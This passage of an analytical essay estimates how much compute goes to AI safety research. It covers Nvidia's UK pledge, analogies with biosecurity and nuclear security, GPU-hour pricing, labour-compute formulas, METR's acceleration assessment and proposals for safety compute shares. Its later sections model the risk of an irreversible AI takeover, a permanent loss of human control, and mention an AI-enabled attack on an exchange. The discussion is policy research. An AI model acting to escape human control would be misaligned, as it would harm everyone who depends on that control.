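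The recipients include BOLD, a laboratory led by Oxford University; SOFAIR, a project led by University College London; and Imperial College London. They will work on the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and protection against real-world threats. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) adds robotics safety to the list and notes that Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Britain does have the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The country's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the pledge. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) links the extra compute to testing autonomous agents and finding ways to reduce their risks.

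If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, $50 million a year pays for 20 million H100-hours, or about 2,300 H100s running continuously. That is enough for more than 400 projects the size of Gemma Scope, but only two or three training runs of 10²⁵ operations. It would cover fewer hours if Nvidia valued the computing at a higher price. The 2,300 chips are only about a twentieth of the number estimated for Anthropic's safety work. The annual pledge is worth about a seventh of what Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025.

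Public research clusters also provide some compute. The government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation, pays for Isambard-AI, which NVIDIA's *The AI Makers* calls the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week* puts it at 5,000 Grace Hopper chips, each of which contains a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The whole machine could run the computation for Gemma Scope in about nine hours. But researchers in other sciences use it as well, and its total capacity is about 0.3 percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet. JADE, a consortium of 20 universities and the Turing Institute led by Oxford, also supports AI safety work, according to NVIDIA's *‘AI Maker, Not an AI Taker’*.

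These programmes make the shortage of chips look less severe than the shortage of access to models. All the published experiments on small open models described above would fit easily within Nvidia's yearly allowance. None of the announcements promises access to a private model's internals, and Nvidia does not control the weights of Claude or GPT. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has urged Britain to adopt open models for critical work instead of relying on proprietary systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models also help Nvidia's business, since the people who run them need chips.

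Outside researchers who accept the pledge will depend on Nvidia, which has an interest in rapid AI growth. Huang said in the same week that he would stop selling chips to a customer building unsafe AI, though he would talk to the customer first and thinks current fears are overblown (The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026)). Nvidia could also withdraw its research support. Still, a public pledge with a dollar value is much easier to include in an estimate of neglectedness than a developer's unpublished internal allocation.

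### Scarce inputs in biosecurity

Biosecurity has several scarce inputs, and different organisations control them. Scientists who handle the most dangerous viruses need laboratories of the highest containment level, and the world has only a few dozen. Samples can be even harder to get. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have the World Health Organization's permission to keep the smallpox virus. A researcher elsewhere who wants to test a drug against live smallpox cannot buy a sample, much as an alignment researcher cannot buy Claude's weights.

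Frontier AI developers control the chips and model weights used for safety research, and they also need them for sales and the development of more capable models. In biosecurity and nuclear security, governments run or license the laboratories that handle dangerous materials, and they control access mainly to prevent accidents and theft. Those materials are also less central to business. A drug company, for example, does not need smallpox samples to make its most profitable product.

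Manufacturing capacity is a closer parallel to compute. Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Clinical trials took most of that time, and the company then had to make enough doses. A production line that is making a vaccine for a future pandemic cannot make a profitable medicine at the same time, so preparing for pandemics has an opportunity cost for the company, just as safety compute does. During the covid pandemic, the US government used emergency powers to give vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies.

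Much biosecurity work, however, does not need drug companies' scarce factories. People can monitor sewage for new viruses, screen orders for synthetic DNA, improve ventilation and stockpile masks without them. Developing a vaccine also depends on patients and regulators, whom a company cannot quickly move between projects.

AI protein design complicates the claim that compute access matters more in AI than in biosecurity, because it makes part of biosecurity dependent on chips. Scientists use AI models to predict the shapes of proteins and to design new ones for use in an outbreak, as drugs that might block a virus or vaccines that might train the immune system to recognise it. Some of Nvidia's planned British investments overlap with this work, including one in Boltz, a start-up that develops AI models of biological molecules.

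Biological AI models have mostly used little compute. Google DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaFold 2, which made protein structure prediction accurate enough for widespread use, in about 11 days on chips with a combined theoretical speed roughly equal to that of eight H100s. Development used more compute, but anyone can download and run the finished model. Some biological models are larger, such as the largest ESM3 protein model, which EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, trained in 2024 with about 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as GPT-3 needed. The company released a small version but not the weights of the largest, so biologists who need that model depend on the company for access, much as alignment researchers who need Claude depend on Anthropic.

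Even after designing a protein, scientists have to make it, see whether it binds to the virus, and test it in animals and people. More chips can give them better candidates but cannot replace the trials or the manufacturing. In alignment research, the whole experiment usually runs on chips. Biosecurity researchers who measure whether AI models could help someone make a weapon are an exception, because they need access to the latest models and depend on the same companies as AI safety researchers.

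### Scarce inputs in nuclear security

In nuclear security, governments control nearly everything scarce: the weapons, the secret information about how they work, and most of the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium that could be used to make them. Inspectors can enter a country's nuclear sites only under agreements with its government. An outside expert who wants to reduce the risk of nuclear war may need a security clearance, a satellite image or a meeting with a minister, but seldom needs a supercomputer.

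Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium. Both are physical, and a government can restrict them more easily than ideas. But the analogy doesn't hold for research, because an alignment team needs more chips to run more experiments, while nuclear security usually improves when fewer people have weapons-grade material. Between 1993 and 2013, for example, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme, and the United States bought it as fuel for power stations. This work didn't require a growing supply of weapons-grade uranium.

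Stockpile stewardship is the strongest counterexample. The United States carried out its last full nuclear test in 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have had to judge without such tests whether ageing warheads are still safe and would work. They examine warheads, do smaller physical experiments and simulate explosions on supercomputers, checking the simulations against data from more than a thousand earlier tests. The government would find it much harder to forgo testing if it didn't have these computers.

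This takes a great deal of compute. The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which pays for the machines, the software and many of the scientists, received roughly $800 million a year in the mid-2020s, about 4 percent of the government's spending on its weapons laboratories and factories. Its newest machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million and in late 2024 became the fastest on the public list of supercomputers. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic AI uses. That is close to the estimate of 43,000 H100 equivalents for Anthropic's safety work, although weapons scientists mostly need more precise arithmetic.

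Nuclear stockpile stewardship also needs large amounts of compute, and it competes with AI developers for similar chips. But it is an imperfect comparison for AI safety research for two reasons. Much of the work maintains a nuclear arsenal, and whether that makes the world safer is disputed. More importantly for access, the government owns the computers and bought them for this purpose, so Livermore's scientists can run simulations without persuading a company to give up customers or delay its next product. Secrecy keeps most outsiders away from the weapons codes, as it keeps them away from frontier models' weights, but the people with access work for the institution responsible for the warheads' safety.

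The budget is also public, so anyone estimating how neglected stewardship is can include the $800 million. If a company paid for the same machines out of its general computing budget, with no separate line for the programme, the estimate would miss that spending, as estimates for AI safety do.

### The version of the claim that survives

AI companies have more control over research on reducing the dangers they create than companies do in biosecurity or nuclear security. Many important AI safety experiments need only a few chips, but to learn whether a safety method works on the most capable models, researchers need those models' weights and enough chips to retrain and run them. Usually only the company that built the model can provide both. The company also wants the chips for its customers and its capabilities teams, and does not have to publish how it divides them. AI safety is not unique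 in needing compute, and vaccine factories, restricted virus samples and weapons computers each share some of these features.

The claim would be weaker if open models kept pace with private ones, or if developers gave outside researchers secure access to weights and the chips to run them. It would be stronger if AI agents kept reducing the cost of producing research ideas, because experiments would then make up more of the total cost of research. On present evidence, an outside group working with small open models can buy most of what it needs. A group that wants to test its findings on a frontier model also needs the developer's permission, whatever its budget.

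## Converting compute into dollars and researchers

Foundations report grants in dollars, organisations report staff as headcount, and developers measure compute in GPU-hours. To include all three in one estimate of R, an analyst has to convert the GPU-hours into dollars and then work out how much research those dollars buy compared with the same amount spent on salaries.

### Three prices for a GPU-hour

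The lowest price for compute is usually the one the company itself pays. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its fleet grew from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents over the year. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100 equivalents and supplied 7.9 billion H100-hours, at about $2 each. This is within the $1.50 to $3 range that Denain and Wu assume when they convert training compute into dollars.

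A company that owns its chips, as Google does, pays no hourly rent, so its hourly cost depends on how long it expects a chip to last. Suppose a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. The hardware then costs $1.14 an hour over four years of constant use, or $0.76 an hour over six, before electricity and buildings. The investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last too long, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (Jeong, 2026).

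Outsiders pay the market rental price, which was unstable in 2026. On 7 September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22 percent from $2.69 a month earlier. Old chips normally get cheaper when new ones come out, but Jeong attributes the rise to companies renting H100s because they could not get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures cover different samples and dates, so the gap between them does not reflect only the discounts that customers negotiate.

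When chips are short, the opportunity cost of using them can exceed what the company pays for them. If an hour on an H100 would earn a company $5 from customers after other expenses, a safety experiment that takes that hour costs the company $5, even if it pays its cloud provider only $2. An experiment that runs overnight on otherwise idle chips costs little more than the electricity. Developers do not publish their opportunity costs and may not know them. An hour taken from capabilities research has no sale price, so managers have to guess what the displaced experiment would have been worth.

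The dollar estimate depends heavily on the price used. Anthropic may have had about 43,000 H100 equivalents for safety work at the end of 2025, which would supply 377 million H100-hours in a year.

| Price used | Per H100-hour | Value of 43,000 H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Company's cost, from OpenAI's 2025 average | $2.04 | $0.77 billion |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $1.03 billion |
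| Advertised rentals, October 2026 | $3.53 | $1.33 billion |
| Opportunity cost, illustrative | $5.00 | $1.88 billion |

The rental price is usually best for estimating R, because it is roughly what a donor would have to pay to supply the same chips. The company's cost is more useful for checking an estimate against its accounts. The opportunity cost shows how much the company is giving up for safety, but it is a poor measure of how much computing power the researchers have. If customers became willing to pay twice as much, the opportunity cost of the safety team's chips would rise, but the team could not run any more experiments.

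### Why dollars and operations diverge

A constant budget buys more computation over time because new chips do more work per dollar. Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy* summarises an economic study of the United States estimating that spending on AI compute grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by over 200 percent. At exactly those rates, spending would multiply by 2.4 each year and capacity by 3, so each dollar would buy 25 percent more capacity than the year before. A safety team with a flat budget of $100 million would have almost twice as much computation after three years.

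Counting chips would also understate this growth. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, that was 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter, but the total computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful.

Shortages can raise rental prices for a while. $100 million would have rented 37 million H100-hours at Ornn's August price, but only 30 million a month later. Nvidia's newer B200 then cost $6.75 an hour. If it does the work of 2.5 H100s, the ratio Dean and Larsen used for the similar GB200, the work of one H100-hour cost $2.70 on a B200, compared with $3.28 on an H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a B200 price of $9.52 an hour by 28 November, or about $3.80 for the same work,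 though this figure may come from a different index.

Denain and Wu convert operations to dollars by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. A chip's actual speed is its theoretical maximum times the fraction of that maximum the job achieves, which they put at 15 to 35 percent for initial training. On chips as fast as an H100, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost $12 million at the highest speed and lowest price in their ranges, and $56 million at the lowest speed and highest price.

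An analyst comparing safety compute with grants needs to express both in dollars from the same year. Counting operations is more useful for tracking the size of experiments, but the models that safety researchers study are growing too. If a flat budget buys twice as many operations after three years, while a frontier training run needs ten times as many, the budget pays for a fifth as many experiments at any given fraction of frontier scale.

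### From a percentage to a sum of money

The dollar value of a company's safety compute is its annual compute spending, times the share used for research, times the published share of research compute that goes to safety. For example, a developer that spends $20 billion a year on compute and uses 60 percent of it for research has $12 billion of research compute. If 6 percent of that goes to safety, as Anthropic estimated for itself in July 2026, the safety compute is worth $720 million a year.

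Anthropic was spending about twice that much by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The 6 percent estimate is based on a week in that quarter. If research again took 60 percent of the spending, and safety work took 6 percent of that, safety work received about $360 million in three months, slightly more than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to the field in all of 2025. At that rate, safety work would receive $1.44 billion a year.

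The research share is the least certain number in this calculation because Anthropic has not published one for 2026. At 40 percent, the annual figure would be $960 million, and at the 68 percent in Dean and Larsen's example, it would be $1.63 billion. The bill also includes infrastructure, which may not all support research. A figure of around a billion dollars is plausible, but the estimate is not accurate to two significant digits.

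Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together made about $385 million in grants in 2025. Smaller funders would raise that total, and grants have grown since, but the illustrative $720 million is nearly twice as large, and the estimate for Anthropic is almost four times as large. Adding $720 million to the $385 million would nearly triple R, and under the k/R formula the next dollar would look about a third as valuable as before. But this assumes a dollar of chips is interchangeable with a dollar of salary, which is true only when a field has the right amount of each.

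### Staff and compute in one formula

Researchers and chips are complements: each becomes more useful when there is more of the other. The formula that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt puts numbers on this. Greenblatt explained it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He starts from the assumption that if a company's employees all worked X times as fast and had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go X times as fast. His best guess at how the two inputs share the credit is

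progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If L is annual spending on staff and C is annual spending on compute, an extra staff dollar adds 0.55/L of current progress and an extra compute dollar adds 0.45/C. In a safety field that spends $50 million on staff and $100 million on compute, an extra staff dollar adds about 2.4 times as much progress as an extra compute dollar, since (0.55/50) ÷ (0.45/100) ≈ 2.4. If the field spends the same amount on staff but only $10 million on compute, an extra compute dollar adds about 4 times as much progress as an extra staff dollar.

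Progress depends on how a budget is split between staff and compute, as well as on its size. A field that spends $140 million on staff and $10 million on compute has the same total as one that spends $50 million on staff and $100 million on compute, but under the formula the first makes more than a third less progress. The best split of any budget is 55 percent staff and 45 percent compute, because an extra dollar then adds the same amount of progress whichever it is spent on.

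Doubling compute with constant staff multiplies progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. The marginal value of staff also rises by 37 percent, since each researcher has more compute to work with, while the marginal value of compute falls by about 32 percent. But in the k/R formula, doubling R halves the value of the next dollar, whether that dollar buys compute or staff.

The extra researcher produces 37 percent more research, but doesn't necessarily do 37 percent more good. If returns to progress are logarithmic, each unit of that research is worth 27 percent less, which exactly cancels the gain. More company compute then doesn't change the value of hiring another safety researcher. If returns diminish more slowly, more compute makes hiring more valuable.

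### How well the formula fits safety research

Greenblatt chose his exponents by judgement, and he chose them for research that makes AI more capable. He considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse, and says the choice makes a big difference. It does here as well:

| Exponents (labour, compute) | $50m staff, $100m compute: staff dollar relative to compute dollar | $50m staff, $10m compute: compute dollar relative to staff dollar | Rise in the value of staff when compute doubles |
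|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 4.7 times | 2.1 times | 23% |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2.4 times | 4.1 times | 37% |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.9 times | 11.7 times | 62% |

A field with very little compute should buy more of it under all three pairs of exponents. When compute is plentiful, the answer is less certain, because under the last pair a dollar spent on compute is still slightly better than one spent on researchers.

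Safety research probably has no single pair of exponents, since theory needs few chips and tests on frontier models need many. The field's average exponents would change with the mix of projects, and the exponents could differ between a company with thousands of chips per safety researcher and a university group with eight chips in total.

Labour in the formula also includes how fast people work, but money spent on staff mostly buys more people. Greenblatt considers extra people much less useful than the same multiple of speed, since a larger team has to divide the work and keep everyone informed. If quadrupling a team is only as good as doubling everyone's speed, the exponent on staff spending falls from 0.55 to about 0.28. A staff dollar would then achieve only 1.2 times as much as a compute dollar in the field with $100 million of compute. In the field with $10 million, a compute dollar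 would achieve 8 times as much as a staff dollar.

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes smaller than about thirtyfold, which includes the increase from $10 million to $100 million of compute but not a comparison between eight chips and 43,000.

Research compute and labour may also substitute for each other less easily than Greenblatt's formula assumes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general equation with an extra parameter, σ, that measures how easily they do so. Greenblatt's formula is the special case where σ equals 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input holds research back more. As σ approaches zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so extra chips don't help a team that lacks people to use them.

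The results change considerably if σ is 0.5, with the same weights and a dollar of each input treated as one unit. In the field with $50 million of staff and $10 million of compute, a compute dollar would achieve about 20 times as much as a staff dollar, instead of 4 times. Doubling that field's compute would make staff 2.8 times as valuable. But in the field that already had $100 million of compute, doubling it would raise progress by only 17 percent, compared with 37 percent under Greenblatt's formula. Greenblatt thinks his formula is closer to the truth, at least for moderate changes. If he is wrong, adding up dollars is even more misleading, because high spending on one input does less to make up for low spending on the other.

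### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from compute

The two inputs are hard to separate even with access to a company's records, as a dispute about Anthropic shows. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and assesses their risks, had staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on model performance, training compute and headcount. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

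METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

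METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions extended to the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

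Tadepalli replied later in November that METR had given AI too much of the credit. Ruling out training compute does not rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company, as Tadepalli expects, gives them K times as much compute. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55 percent of the increase and compute 45 percent.

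Applying that split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute, leaving 20 percent unexplained. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives these figures. It also quotes Anthropic staff whose accounts fit Tadepalli's argument, including one who said they were short of ideas and compute but no longer of code.

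The disagreement matters because the same acceleration could have come about in very different ways. A company could double the pace of research by doubling both labour and compute. If it kept compute constant, labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also holds compute constant. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes that doubling overall progress requires finding better algorithms two to three times as fast, and she gives labour and compute equal weight. Researchers would then have to be four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easier ideas run out sooner at the faster pace.

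Anthropic's staff informally report that their productivity has risen about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's reading better than Tadepalli's. If experiment compute had grown in step with productivity, a two- or threefold gain would have been enough. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Greenblatt had earlier doubted a reported fourfold gain at Anthropic and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55.

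Tadepalli's split assumes that the company can get more compute at a steady price. It must get the extra compute by buying chips or diverting them from training and customers. If each addition costs more than the last, the company will add less compute, and AI will deserve more of the credit. Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Rental prices rose much less than that during 2026, although they do not include the cost of turning customers away.

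The result also depends on the exponents. With an exponent of 0.7 for labour, which Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, the same method gives AI 56 percent of the acceleration, and Tadepalli's claim that AI's share is below half would be wrong. Tadepalli responds that companies appear to spend more on research compute than on research staff, so if they divide their money sensibly, compute should have a weight of at least 45 percent. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because a company racing its competitors may not have found the best split.

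Part of the dispute is about which results to credit to AI. METR may have included the results of extra experiments because nobody would have thought of those experiments without AI. Tadepalli allows for that reading, which would make the two estimates compatible. Either way, if AI makes every researcher in a company four times as productive but only the capabilities teams get four times the compute, the formula implies that those teams would work four times as fast and the safety team only 2.1 times as fast.

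A smaller experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), looked at labour more directly. Bravansky and Mahamud gave participants eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one engineering task with a clear score, so it provides little evidence about choosing which safety question to study.

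### AI agents as labour bought with compute

AI agents weaken the distinction between compute and researchers, because a company can now get research labour by running more chips. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Chen and colleagues valued a human researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day, which is half the list price of the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use.

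Running the models costs OpenAI less than the list prices outside customers pay. If the cost is half the list price, the researcher uses $1,200 of compute a day. For the heaviest users, *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026) cites OpenAI data showing up to $2.5 million of use a year for one researcher, and 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace cannot last, because it would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year, but a figure from one month can be badly out of date by the next quarter.

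These sums measure the resources researchers use rather than the work they complete. Three agents working in parallel add less than three colleagues would if a person has to explain each task and check the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

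Greenblatt's formula can include agents if the chips that run them count as labour and only the chips that run experiments count as compute. Suppose the team with $50 million of staff and $100 million of experiment compute moves $50 million of that compute to agents, and a dollar of agents does as much work as $5 of staff. Its effective labour rises from $50 million to $300 million, its experiment compute halves, and its progress almost doubles. If a dollar of agents did only as much work as a dollar of staff, the same move would raise progress by about 7 percent, and moving more than about $63 million would reduce progress below its starting level.

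In both cases the team's headcount and total compute stay the same. An analyst who knew only those two numbers would see no change, even if the team's output had doubled. An analyst who counted the agents as staff and also included their chips in the compute total would count the same resource twice. Analysts could avoid both errors only if developers reported the compute that runs safety agents separately from the compute used for experiments.

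Researchers outside the companies have to buy this labour at list prices. Giving all 600 technical safety staff in the 2025 field count the same $2,400 a day would cost about $360 million a year, none of which would pay for salaries or experiments. Coefficient Giving committed roughly that amount to the whole field in 2025.

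## How much safety compute has been proposed and what it might achieve

Outside researchers have proposed that developers devote a quarter or a third of their resources to safety. Anthropic estimates that it devotes about 6 percent of its research compute to safety. The proposals use different denominators, and most give little reason for the exact number. The economist Li Gan has modelled how a larger share might change the chance of a catastrophe, but his results depend on guesses about risk that nobody can yet check.

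### Proposed shares and caps

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. It called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and Gan cites this proposal as a forerunner of the compute plans. A budget covers salaries as well as chips, so a company could meet this target with many researchers and little compute.

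The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 70 percent of their total compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone they call Automated Coder. Their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030.

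The proposed minimum for safety compute would start at about 5 percent, which is meant to be low enough to be harmless even if companies spent it all on capabilities. It would rise to 25 percent once the rules seemed to be producing safety progress without much capabilities progress. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so auditors would not need to judge whether each project was about safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

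Dean and Larsen, from the same organisation, would cap capabilities research directly. In their example of a company that slows down, non-capabilities research rises from 4 to 11 percent of compute. The cap alone would not guarantee that rise, since the company could use all the freed chips to serve customers. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute and a progressive tax below it. Under that proposal, safety research would compete with capabilities research for limited compute unless the rules exempted it.

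ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links the share to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies would commit 25 percent of compute to safety by the time models score 205, and more after that. ptd considers this far too little, because the AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything at about 210. But ptd thinks companies might agree to it, and that it would set a useful precedent.

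The table expresses the proposals as shares of research compute, based on Dean and Larsen's example company, which initially uses 68 percent of its compute for research.

| Proposal | Proposed level | Share of what | Safety as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors | At least one third | Research and development budgets | 33%, if compute follows the rest of the budget |
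| ptd | 25% at a score of 205 | Compute | 25% if this means research compute, 37% if it means all compute |
| Lifland and colleagues | 5%, rising to 25% | All compute | 7%, rising to 83% |
| Dean and Larsen's example | 11% | All compute | 37%, if all the non-capabilities research concerns safety |

If safety research received a quarter of all compute, it would have 37 percent of research compute, assuming total research compute stayed the same. Under Lifland and colleagues' plan, its share would be 83 percent because the plan also cuts capabilities research to 5 percent of all compute.

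### Safety costs in nuclear plants

ptd's 25 percent comes from nuclear power. According to the post, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs at the lower bound, and ptd chose the midpoint.

The score of 205 comes from comparing an AI attack with the Chernobyl disaster. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at about $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because a 5-point gain used to accompany a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete. The 36 points between 169 and 205 therefore represent 7.2 doublings, or about 147 times the danger. Multiplying the Binance loss by 147 gives $440 billion to $880 billion, a range that includes the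 Chernobyl figure.

ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the threshold depends on it almost entirely. If danger doubled every 10 points, the same reasoning would put the threshold at about 241. If it doubled every 3 points, the threshold would be about 191.

The 25 percent share is based on an analogy with nuclear plants, where much of the safety spending pays for equipment that protects only the plant itself, such as a containment building and emergency cooling. The closest equivalent in AI is safeguard compute, so a company could follow the analogy and spend the whole 25 percent on misuse classifiers and monitors without doing any more safety research.

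Nuclear engineers also know fairly well which equipment prevents a meltdown. Regulators set a safety standard, and the cost of meeting it determines the share of spending that goes to safety. For highly capable AI, nobody knows what would meet a comparable standard, so the necessary share could be much lower or higher than 25 percent. Still, the nuclear industry operates with safety costs of this size, which weakens the objection that a quarter is unaffordable.

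Lifland and colleagues discuss a rule based on the level of risk. In their example, each of three companies could run about a 1 percent risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover, which they call enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### How Gan's model works

Gan's model starts at Automated Coder and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The modeled company gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, so each group gets more compute even if its share stays the same.

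More compute speeds up capabilities research, but with diminishing returns. Halving the compute slows the research by about 29 percent. Better models also speed it up, tenfold by the end. If a company halved the share of its compute used for capabilities research from the start, it would finish after 22.1 months instead of 18.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The chance of it per month, if it has not happened yet, is called the hazard:

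hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up for as long as models of a given capability are in use. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. At full speed, the two contribute equally to the total hazard, three-quarters of which falls in the second half of capabilities progress. Slowing down adds state risk because the company spends longer at each level of capability, but it leaves step risk unchanged.

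S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. With 5 percent of compute, safety research adds 0.086 a month, enough to halve the hazard about every eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising the share from 5 to 14.8 percent makes total learning 36 percent faster:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(14.8 / 5) ≈ 1.36

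The hazard then halves about every six months.

H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

Gan's regulator can take extra safety compute from customers or capabilities research, the only two sources, within two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late. Because the value of services grows with the square root of the compute used to serve customers, the company can take 22 percent of that compute before reaching the first limit. This would lower customers' share of the company's compute from 45 to 35.2 percent.

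### Results when customers give up compute

If the company moves those chips to safety research for the whole period, the safety share rises to 14.8 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers the chance further, to 51 percent in the best schedule Gan found. In that schedule, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls to 5 percent by the halfway point in capabilities. Both schedules take the same 11.5 percent from customers, and neither delays capabilities.

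Early safety research helps more because it reduces the risk from everything that follows. It also takes less from customers, who lose fewer chips and would get less use from each one while models are weaker. But Gan assumes that how much researchers learn depends on safety's share of compute, not the number of chips. Total compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so a third of it at the start is the same number of chips as about 4 percent at the end. If researchers learned more from larger amounts of compute, the case for doing safety research early would be weaker.

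Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The best early schedule lowered it to 14 percent.

### When capabilities research should give up compute

Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before dangerous capabilities arrive. With the safety share already at 14.8 percent, moving one more percentage point from capabilities research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than moving it from customers. Customers still lose, because they wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when capabilities research stops and frees its chips for other uses.

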